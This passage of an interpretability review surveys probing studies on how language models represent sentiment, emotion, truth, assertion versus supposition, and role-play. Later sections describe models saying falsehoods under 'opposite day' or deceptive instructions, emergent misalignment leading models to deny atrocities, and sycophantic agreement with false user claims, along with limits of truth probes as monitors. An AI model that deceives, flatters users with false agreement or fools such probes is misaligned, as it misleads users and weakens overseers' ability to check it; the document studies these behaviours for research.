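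The cosine can be high even if the residuals don't cancel completely. If the shared part makes up 0.2 of the squared length in each of 33 events and the residuals are unrelated, averaging leaves the shared part at 0.2 but shrinks the residual part from 0.8 to 0.8/33, or about 0.024. The cosine is then √(0.2/0.224), or about 0.94. A high cosine between averages therefore shows that a direction recurs across events, but that direction can explain little of any one event.

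Reichman, Avsian and Heck report a similar contrast in *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025). They compared neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions with eight sets of human-written texts in several languages. The average activations for each emotion matched well between the two kinds of text, with mean cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 across models. But when they used the space found from the rewritten sentences to classify individual human-written texts, average accuracy was only 39% to 47%.

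If activations followed the additive formula with no interaction, the sentiment difference would be the same for every event. Du and colleagues found large residuals, perhaps because the positive and negative texts report different outcomes. This explanation is simpler than one in which models represent sentiment differently for each event. In the bad version of the restaurant event, the guests have to wait, while in the bad version of a film festival, the selection is limited. The differences would therefore vary even if the model represented the attitude identically each time. A content-matched contrast would instead pair "Happily, the restaurant moved the booking to eight" with "Sadly, the restaurant moved the booking to eight".

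### What remains after removing the shared direction

The residuals contained information about style. Du and colleagues could identify the tone or audience of a new pair of texts by finding the closest average residual. Accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of results with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and 5 to 33 points for audience.

Both texts in a pair have the same style, so subtracting one from the other removes anything that style adds equally to both. Any remaining effect of style is on the contrast between good and bad outcomes. For example, the formal complaint about the restaurant contains "inadequately communicated", while the casual one contains "confusing message". The residual may therefore reflect the vocabulary that each style uses for good and bad news, and shuffling the labels doesn't rule that out.

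In an erasure test, Du and colleagues found the three dimensions that best captured tone or audience in the residuals, then removed them from the residuals of new events. This left 46% to 64% of the style signal. Removing three random dimensions left all of it, and removing dimensions found from shuffled labels left 97% to 99%. The erased dimensions therefore contain information about style. But the researchers edited saved activations after the model ran, so the test doesn't show that the model uses this information.

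They also steered Llama while it was writing. Each prompt contained an event, its outcome, and an instruction to write in one tone without changing the event or outcome. They added a vector to the activations to push the text towards a different target tone. GPT-4o compared the steered text with text written under no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. It judged the steered text closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). The steered text kept the positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases (98.7%).

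This is good evidence that tone can change without reversing the sentiment, although the prompt's instruction to keep the outcome must have helped. It is weaker evidence about the residuals. Du and colleagues made each tone vector by averaging over positive and negative texts, so it represents what a tone adds to both, and the sentiment differences cancel that out. They also didn't steer the sentiment itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attitude can change while the event stays the same.

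### Different emotions about the same event

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, came closer to testing this. They used 480 short event descriptions covering 160 everyday scenarios, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome. They instructed Llama 3.2 3B to respond to each description with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. The model therefore had to respond happily to bad outcomes as well as good ones.

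For each event, the researchers averaged the activations across all six emotions and subtracted that average from each emotion's activation. This removed whatever the event contributed equally to all six. They then averaged the remainders for each emotion across all events to get one vector per emotion. The event description was identical in all six conditions, so neither its outcome nor its wording could explain the differences between the vectors. Adding these vectors to the model's activations, without any emotional instruction, produced the intended emotion in 91% of responses to new events.

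This experiment keeps the event fixed more strictly than the others here. But its six prompts named different emotions, and a probe could already separate the vectors perfectly at the first layer, so the vectors may partly represent the words of the instruction. The success rate also measures only the emotion of the response, so steering could have changed what the model claimed about the event.

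Emotions differ in more than how positive or negative they are. Anger and sadness, for example, are both negative, but anger is usually more agitated. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that the representations of emotions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B were organized much as psychologists organize emotions, by pleasantness and intensity. So some of what a single sentiment direction misses may still be sentiment rather than information about the event.

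Vocabulary is a confound for emotion just as it is for commitment. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories in which a character feels an emotion that the text never names. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried the same approach on similar stories with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors for all the words in a story was enough to tell twelve emotions apart with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about grief contains many words that often appear near "grief", so its vocabulary can still reveal the emotion when the word itself is left out.

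Word averages can't explain every result. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' prompts, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. In the late layers, the "happy" vector was more active during the party description when the marriage was going well, so the model must have carried something forward from the earlier sentence. It could have been the couple's mood or simply the fact that the marriage was in trouble.

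### Whose emotion is it?

An emotion vector can be active when nobody in the text expresses that emotion. In one prompt, a user says they feel "really great" because a dose of Tylenol has taken away all their pain. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, made the "terrified" vector more active in the late layers. The user expressed the same attitude in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger. A monitor that used this vector to measure the speaker's sentiment would wrongly label the user as terrified.

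Sofroniew and colleagues also varied the emotions of a user and an AI assistant independently in written dialogues. The vector for the current speaker's emotion was very similar whether the user or the assistant was speaking, and so was the vector for the other person's emotion. But the current-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal. A cosine near zero is weak evidence alone, but the same method found close matches between the user and the assistant, so the lack of a match between current and other speakers is more informative. The pattern also appeared when the speakers were called Person 1 and Person 2, so the model didn't seem to have a special representation for the assistant's emotions. Researchers could test commitment similarly by having two speakers make the same claim and varying how firmly each one makes it.

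The model also represented the emotions of people who weren't speaking. Each of 16 scenarios described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. At each repeat mention, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's stayed low.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing sign of an emotional state that stays active throughout a speaker's turn. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which speakers expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data. The model may instead retrieve a character's emotion from earlier text when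 the emotion becomes relevant.

Adding an emotion direction to a model's activations doesn't necessarily change what the model reports about itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added directions for several emotions and for pain to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With the joy, anger or calm direction added, 90% to 100% of Llama's completions contained matching vocabulary. But with the pain or sadness direction added, the models did not name pain significantly more often than they did with the text alone.

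## Do models distinguish what is asserted from what is supposed, imagined or reported?

A speaker can bring up a claim without asserting it, by supposing it, telling it as part of a story or reporting that somebody else believes it. If a model keeps force apart from content, its activations should show which of these the speaker is doing, while its representation of whether the claim is true stays the same. A direct test would put one claim in four frames:

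- It is the case that Riga is in Estonia.
- Suppose that Riga is in Estonia.
- In the novel, Riga is in Estonia.
- Casey believes that Riga is in Estonia.

The claim "Riga is in Estonia" is false whichever opening phrase, or frame, comes before it, but only "It is the case that" commits the speaker to it. Researchers would train one probe to identify the frame and another to tell whether the claim is true, both on the activation at "Estonia". The truth probe has to score the claim rather than the whole sentence, because "Casey believes that Riga is in Estonia" is true if Casey believes the false claim.

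If a model represents force separately from content, the frame probe should work on new claims, and a truth probe trained on plain assertions should rank true claims above false ones in every frame. Half the claims in each frame should be true, since people may use "suppose" and "believes" more often with claims that are false or in doubt. Like the tests on hedges, this test needs new wordings, such as "let's say", and a neutral opening of similar length as a control.

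No published study appears to have run this test in full, but several have run parts of it.

### Premises that a probe takes as given

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how truth probes respond to earlier sentences, mostly in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. One of their prompts tells the model that it is looking at a picture and that the description "Four children are playing in some water" is correct. This is the premise. The hypothesis is that "The children are wet" is also correct. They compared the probe's probability for the hypothesis with and without the premise:

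premise effect = probability with the premise − probability without it

The effect should be positive when the premise supports the hypothesis and negative when the premise contradicts it. The average effect mostly had the expected sign, even for probes trained on data without premises.

Schouten and colleagues then changed the prompt to call the premise incorrect. A model that relies on what the prompt says should stop treating the premise as support, while one that relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true should ignore the change. The table shows results for one type of probe in the smaller model. Each gap is the average probability for hypotheses that the premise supports minus the average for hypotheses that it contradicts.

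| Test material | Premises in the probe's training data | Gap when the prompt calls the premise correct | Gap when it calls the premise incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | No | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| School science questions | Yes | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Picture descriptions | No | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Picture descriptions | Yes | 0.80 | 0.62 |

On the science questions, calling the premise incorrect removed most of the gap. On the picture descriptions it removed little or none, although the model had no access to the picture and so no other basis for judging what it showed. The probe seems to have responded to the words of the description whether or not the prompt presented them as true. Some of the gap may be unrelated to the premises, though, because a known flaw in the picture dataset lets classifiers guess many labels from the hypothesis alone.

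Irrelevant text moved the probes too. For the science probe trained without premises, replacing the premise with random characters changed the probability by about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise had about 90% of the real one's effect. Training with premises cut these figures to 52% and 58%. So if "suppose that" lowered a truth probe's score, it would be hard to tell whether the supposition or just the extra text caused the drop.

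The probes' directions also had some causal influence. In the 13-billion-parameter model, moving a premise's activations towards "false" lowered the probability of hypotheses the premise supported, by at most about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of those it contradicted.

Schouten and colleagues never asked a model to suppose a premise, and a premise effect alone wouldn't show that a model distinguishes supposing from asserting. If the van always waits when the gate is closed, "the van will wait" follows from both "Suppose the gate is closed" and "The gate is closed". The difference appears when the supposition ends. After "but that was only a supposition", the premise should stop affecting later sentences, and the speaker has nothing to retract. A probe applied at that point would be much more informative.

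### Neither true nor false

Most truth probes classify every statement as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third class, "neither", and tested it on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. For example, "The city of Mâcon is located in France" is true, "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" is false, and "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither, because the researchers made up both places.

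They first searched the part of each statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for the tokens most informative about the statement's truth. They then trained three linear probes, each separating one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, and converted the three scores into probabilities. For comparison, they had two-way probes output "neither" when they didn't yield a single label. The two-way probes still often classified statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probes made far fewer mistakes and generalized better to new topics.

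Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. The directions had an effective dimension of 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas it would be 1 if they lay on a single line. A low score for truth therefore doesn't imply a high score for falsehood.

This third class, however, depends on what a statement is about, not on what the speaker does with it. Someone who says that Staakess is in Marbate flatly asserts it, and a probe could pick out such statements just by detecting unfamiliar names. "Suppose that Riga is in Latvia" contains a true claim about familiar places, but the speaker doesn't assert it. If adding "suppose that" raised the "neither" score, that would suggest the probe was responding to force.

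Dies, Maynard and colleagues extended this work to fiction and to 21 models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025). They added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which comes from a cartoon, and labelled them "neither" as well. Then they retrained the probe with either the fictional or the made-up statements counted as true, and checked what share of the actually true statements it stopped classifying as true. The median share was below 8% in every dataset.

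Prompting gave very different results. Dies and colleagues gave models 100 made-up or fictional statements, then asked about a true statement that the model had previously called true. For statements about city locations, models stopped calling it true in a median of 51% to 53% of cases after made-up statements and 27% after fictional ones.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Retraining a probe changes how it classifies the activations but not the activations themselves, because the model still reads each statement on its own. The low figures show that a probe can separate true statements from the rest under several labelling schemes, but not that a model's representation of truth is stable while it reads fiction. Researchers could test that by applying the original probe to true statements that come after the 100 fictional ones.

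Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, made the opposite choice about fiction and labelled "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on facts about the world worked well on facts about stories, and probes trained on facts about stories worked well on facts about the world. The model may represent "correct according to the relevant source" in much the same way for novels and the world. But the probes may also have tracked how likely the text is, since text about the books makes the correct sentence about Frodo more likely than an incorrect one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this concern about truth probes in general.

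Neither of these studies held a claim fixed and added "in the novel" to it, although research on role-play has compared a labelled science-fiction story with a conversation in character. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) did hold a sentence fixed, in an experiment on imagination. A model that processes both images and text wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the object in the picture. The researchers told it to imagine a different object as it wrote, told it not to think about that object, or gave no such instruction. The model's concept representations changed with the instruction. A model can therefore represent something that it isn't asserting, but the experiment doesn't show that its activations mark the object as imagined.

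### Probable, impossible and inconceivable events

People often suppose or imagine things that could never happen, so a representation of plausibility could easily be mistaken for a representation of supposition. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of event descriptions that differ in plausibility for *Shades of Zero*. Chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using yesterday is inconceivable. People consistently sorted the events into these four categories, but they rated the probability of impossible and inconceivable events as equally close to zero.

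Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used these descriptions to find what they call modal difference vectors. They took pairs of sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven" and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer", and recorded the activation at each final full stop. For probable and impossible events, the vector is:

modal difference vector = average of (activation for the probable event − activation for the impossible event)

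Each of the six pairs of categories has its own vector. New pairs of sentences were classified by checking which sentence's activation lay further along the relevant vector.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors sorted sentences from three other datasets at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better. The vectors could also distinguish "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. Results for smaller models were mixed. During training, a model first learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest, and only later learned to separate improbable events from impossible ones, which was the last distinction to appear.

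There is some preliminary evidence that the vectors affect behaviour. Gemma 2 2B's continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" included "spoon" and "bottle of milk". They included "smile" when the vector for inconceivable events was added.

To compare the vectors with human judgments, Lepori and colleagues measured each sentence's position along three of them and used these positions to predict how people would classify it. The predictions matched people's answers better than predictions based on sentence probability. These examples, which use Gemma 2 9B, show the estimated chance that someone would call an event possible, next to the share of people who did:

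| Event | People | Estimate from modal vectors | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Staying awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The vectors even reflect people's disagreement about staying awake for five days, but they overestimate how many would accept five years.

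A sentence's force is separate from the plausibility of its content. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" asserts something impossible, while "Suppose someone baked a cake inside an oven" supposes something ordinary. The modal vectors come from sentences that all state an event, so they can't show whether a model distinguishes stating from supposing. A probe trained on ordinary text could still confuse plausibility with force if writers tend to suppose stranger things than they assert. The four-frame test should therefore include both plausible and implausible claims in every frame.

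Logical coherence is also a matter of content. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 4B to distinguish coherent statements from incoherent or puzzling ones, such as one describing a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the test items were questions, but the analysis grouped them with the statements.

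### Other people's beliefs

In a well-known story from psychology, somebody moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away, so he still believes it is in the blue one. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues gave stories of this kind to Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes could decode both the main character's belief and the actual state of the world from the models' activations. Schouten and colleagues note that steering with the directions found in this work also improved the models' performance on such stories. This is some of the better evidence that models distinguish what is true from what someone believes, because the two differ in false-belief stories.

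*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examined how a model tracks who believes what. It used stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model gives each character, object and state a kind of internal reference number and stores the matching numbers together. When a question asks about a character's belief, the model uses these numbers to find the right state and then retrieves the word for it. If "Casey believes that the gate is closed" works this way, the model may link the claim to Casey rather than place it on a scale of commitment.

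Words such as "thinks" can also act as cues themselves. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), one character moves an object, so she must know where it is. But when the text referred to her belief explicitly, with words such as "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model favoured the object's old location, possibly because "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief in ordinary text. A probe for reported claims could learn the same association, much as a commitment probe could learn to detect the word "might".

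A reported opinion can also mislead a probe meant to detect truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested probes trained without true/false labels. One common method looks for a direction that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both 0.5. Truth meets these conditions, but so does any other property that holds for exactly one of the two statements.

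Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, to prompts about whether a film review was positive. The probes then accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. A probe that gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 whenever Alice says "positive", and the reverse when she says "negative", meets the training conditions even if she is always wrong. On another dataset, almost half of the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, although all the probes differed only in their random starting values.

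The activations still contained information about both Alice's opinion and the review, which is more than the probe found. They fell into two main groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group had subgroups according to the review.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B. With the standard method, most probes were no better than chance at identifying the review's sentiment. Normalising the activations within clusters raised their average accuracy. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then ended with "I think it is" and a label. A reader would expect the speaker to agree with Alice, so the probes may have picked up what the speaker was about to assert as well as what Alice believed.

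Models may also represent what people in a given era believed separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a probe for an era's beliefs is nearly orthogonal to a truth probe, though near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of separation.

### Moore's paradox

"The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" could easily be true, yet it is absurd to assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this puzzle, and the usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used such sentences to test whether 12 models take the act of assertion into account. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

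Overall, the models ranked Moore's sentences as less sensible than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and more sensible than "The side gate is closed, but it isn't", as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference in most cases, so the models were not just recognising a memorised phrase.

Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence the same and changed what the speaker, Robin, was doing. In one version she sincerely asserted it. In the other, a teacher had asked her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Reading aloud doesn't commit Robin to the gate being closed, so her comment no longer clashes with what she read. Models accepted the sentence more often in the worksheet version, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without.

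Two controls suggest that the worksheet alone didn't cause this. The worksheet raised acceptance of the sentence ending in "but that's okay" by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", in which Robin reads nothing aloud, changed by −4 points with reasoning and 10 without. Robin's words are identical when she asserts and when she reads, so this is close to a test of force with content held fixed.

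Zheng and colleagues also asked which rule of assertion the models apply. They considered four candidate speakers:

- One may say anything that is literally true.
- One follows the same rule when asserting, but may say false things in other acts, such as reading aloud.
- One asserts only what the evidence justifies (the justification norm).
- One asserts only what she believes (the belief norm).

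The speakers that follow the justification norm or the belief norm are also free to say false things when they aren't asserting. The two norms disagree when belief and evidence conflict. Suppose Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. The justification norm allows her to say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that", whereas the belief norm doesn't, because she would be asserting something she doesn't believe.

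Each candidate also prefers informative sentences:

chance of saying a sentence ∝ whether the norm allows it × 1/(number of situations in which it is true)

In one example with four situations, "The gate is closed" is true in three and Moore's sentence is true in two. If Robin is reading aloud and may say either, the sentences have weights of 1/3 and 1/2, which give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A listener who hears Moore's sentence and reasons about this speaker should consider only the situations in which the speaker would say it.

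The models rated what Robin was likely to say in 12 situations. The ratings from Qwen, Gemma and Haiku matched the belief norm most closely, while those from K2 with reasoning matched the belief and justification norms equally. In cases like the skywalk, nearly all the models predicted that Robin would say it was not safe, despite her evidence that it was.

The models then did the reverse task, rating which situation Robin was in when she said Moore's sentence. They often chose situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, she would never have said it. With reasoning, this happened in 27% to 58% of such situations, depending on the model family, and without it in 2% to 34%. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were fully consistent. Qwen and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned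 the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. People might also answer the two sets of questions inconsistently, so the mismatch is weaker evidence for this alone than combined with the traces.

These answers don't show how models represent the difference between asserting and reading aloud. A model might represent Robin as asserting as soon as it reads "The side gate is closed", and use that to judge the rest of her sentence. Or it might not represent this until it reaches the question, and then recall that Moore's sentences are absurd unless somebody is reading aloud. Both processes would produce the same answers. Inconsistent answers are equally hard to interpret, because a model can represent a distinction and still fail to use it.

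Zheng and colleagues' prompts would suit an experiment on activations, because Robin says the same words whether asserting them or reading them aloud from a worksheet, and most of the models have open weights. Researchers could train a probe on the activation at "closed" to distinguish the two cases, then test it on other non-assertive acts, such as an actor's line. They could also copy that activation from the worksheet version into the asserted one and see whether the model starts to accept the sentence.

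## When a model says what it would normally deny, does its internal record of truth change?

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that physicists once believed in. In an ordinary chat, it would deny this. If the model represents truth separately from what its character says, a truth probe should give the aether claim the same low score in and out of character. Two studies from 2026 tested this and seem to disagree. One found that such scores can reverse during a conversation, and the other found that role-play hardly changes them.

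### A factuality score that reverses

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", followed each with "Yes" or "No", and recorded the model's activation at that answer. They trained a linear classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers, which gave them a factuality direction. Because they supplied both answers, they could measure how the model represented even an answer it would never choose.

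In a simple first test, a user tells the model that today is opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, and two examples follow. Before this exchange, the direction cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to new questions. The instruction weakened the separation, and after the examples the non-factual answers scored higher than the factual ones. A direction for ethical answers also reversed.

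The direction had probably captured which answer was expected, and in ordinary chats that is nearly always the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also had to pick out the factual answers on opposite day. The main results below use this stricter direction.

They summarised the scores for a set of questions as a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

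Suppose the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −3, which gives a margin of 5. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the margin is still 5. If it instead changes them to −1 and 2, the margin becomes −3. A negative margin therefore means that the other answer now scores higher, which an equal shift in both scores could not cause.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave Gemma two long conversations that other models had produced, as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed positive throughout, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative in both cases. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way, as the share of correct answers shows:

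| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The reversal also occurred when the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed.

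These changes are easy to undo, which makes a lasting change in the model's knowledge unlikely. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not rise above zero.

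Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. It barely moved after the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. This suggests that the model treats stories differently from sincere conversations, which is the contrast the four-frame test would measure between fiction and assertion. But the stories also differ from the conversations in content, so a closer comparison would put the chakra conversation itself inside a story, as dialogue between two characters.

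A further problem with the consciousness questions is that their content depends on who "you" is. If the model is playing a conscious character, "yes" may be the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" for that character. The direction could then reverse because the question has a different subject, without any change in how the model represents the truth about itself. The study also counts "no" as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The study includes the chakra conversation partly because those questions should be less ambiguous.

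### What Darwin would have believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares two kinds of false claim. Era-believed claims are ones the historical figure being played would have accepted, such as a claim about the aether for Darwin. Era-false claims cover similar topics, but the figure would have rejected them. Since both kinds are false, a probe that tracks only truth should score them alike, whether or not the model is in character. The researchers wrote 120 claims of each kind for each of 15 personas, including Marie Curie, Herodotus and a generic Victorian spiritualist.

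They induced the personas in several ways. The simplest was a system prompt describing the character. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Character training first taught the model to prefer in-character answers over its usual ones, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. The false claims here were denials of historical atrocities or praise for the people responsible.

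The truth probe learned from plain true and false statements. The researchers placed each new claim in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. They set the average score of false statements to 0 and that of true statements to 1. They also tested each model's behaviour by making it state a false claim, then either replying that many experts disagree or asking a question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

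| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model convincingly presented itself as the character in 98% of its answers about identity. Yet its average score for claims believed in the character's era rose only from about 0.38 to 0.43, and it usually backed down when challenged, often while staying in character. It stood by 65% of the true claims the character would have accepted, so it was not giving in to every challenge.

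The three shifts are measured slightly differently. The figures 0.05 and 0.28 measure how far the false claims themselves moved, while the 0.124 for character training measures how much further era-believed claims moved than era-false ones at layer 30. In a separate check, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements around that layer, but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. At layer 56, the character training figure is 0.201, and the same comparison for persona fine-tuning is close to zero. The order of the three methods probably holds, but the shift from character training may be closer to the shift from emergent misalignment than the table suggests.

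Probe scores don't fully predict whether a model will defend a false claim. Models with character training defended false claims slightly more often than misaligned models did, even though their probe scores shifted less. Within the persona models, a claim's probe score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended it.

At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including true ones, but it lowered era-believed claims least. They fell by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for era-false claims and 1.61 for true claims that the persona would also have accepted. At the more reliable layer 56, the prompt raised era-believed claims by 0.86 relative to era-false ones, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas. The paper calls this protection because era-believed claims lose less than the others. These are raw probe scores, so 0.86 is not comparable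 with the 0.28 for emergent misalignment.

Part of this protection may come from the extra text. When Llama was given 32 biographical questions and answers instead of a system prompt, the gap was 0.88. It was 0.67 with biographical facts about the other personas and 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the matching biography, although in the smaller Qwen 3 8B only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

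### How far the two results conflict

Lampinen and colleagues read activations at an answer in the model's own turn, while in the Darwin experiment they were read at the end of a sentence in the user's turn. This could matter, because a model playing Darwin might represent the user's sentence as false and still represent its own answer differently. But position alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the results of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* hardly changed when the researchers moved the statements into the model's turn.

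The choice of claims probably matters more. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals only on topics the conversation had covered, and only after the model had apparently spent several turns making false claims about them. The Darwin prompt gives the character's identity, period and style, but contains no discussion of the aether. The character would make the era-believed claims, but the model has not already said anything close to them, as it has with the chakra claims. Researchers could test this by having the model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns before applying the probe.

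The probes were also trained on different material, which can change what they find. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained one set of probes on plain statements and another on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the two truth directions were almost orthogonal. Directions from differently worded instructions were similar to each other. A low cosine between probes is weak evidence on its own, but the plain-statement probes were also much less accurate on the question format at some layers. A probe trained on questions and answers may therefore track something different from a probe trained on bare statements, even in the same model.

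Lampinen and colleagues' stricter direction may track what the current speaker is sincerely committed to, which would explain most of these results. Training on opposite day couldn't rule this out, because nobody sincerely means the answers they give then. In the chakra conversation, the model's character does mean its answers, but it has no reason to deny general facts, such as that sound needs a medium, so those facts keep their scores. The scores swing during the argument because the speaker changes, and they move little after a story because a storyteller doesn't claim the plot is true. On this account, the direction combines content with speaker commitment, and its reversal is little evidence about whether the model has lost track of the truth.

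Researchers could test this hypothesis by applying both kinds of probe to the same conversations. If the plain-statement probe still scored the chakra claims as false while the question-and-answer probe reversed, the model would have separate records of what is true and what its character maintains. If both probes reversed, the more worrying interpretation would be harder to reject.

Direct instructions to lie are an intermediate case. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether statements were true. They told the models to answer honestly, told them to answer incorrectly, or gave no special instruction. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10% when it was told to answer incorrectly. That instruction changed the activations most in the early and middle layers, while the activations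 in the other two conditions stayed close to each other. In all three conditions, a probe could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". Long and colleagues concluded that the model preserves the facts and changes only its choice of word at a late stage.

Their probes don't establish that. They trained a separate probe for each condition to predict the instructed answer, which is the opposite of the truth when the model is told to lie. Such a probe can learn either sign, so it would work whether the record of truth had stayed the same or reversed. A better test would apply the probe from the honest condition to the deceptive one. An AUROC near 1 for separating true statements from false ones would mean that the record had stayed the same, and an AUROC near 0 would mean that it had reversed.

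### Agreeing to please the user

Models also say false things because a user has said them first. For example, a model may agree with a user that 18 − 12 = 5, although it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) call this sycophantic agreement, and they call agreement with a correct claim genuine agreement. Using arithmetic and simple facts, they found a difference-in-means direction for each in Qwen3-30B. The two directions were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30.

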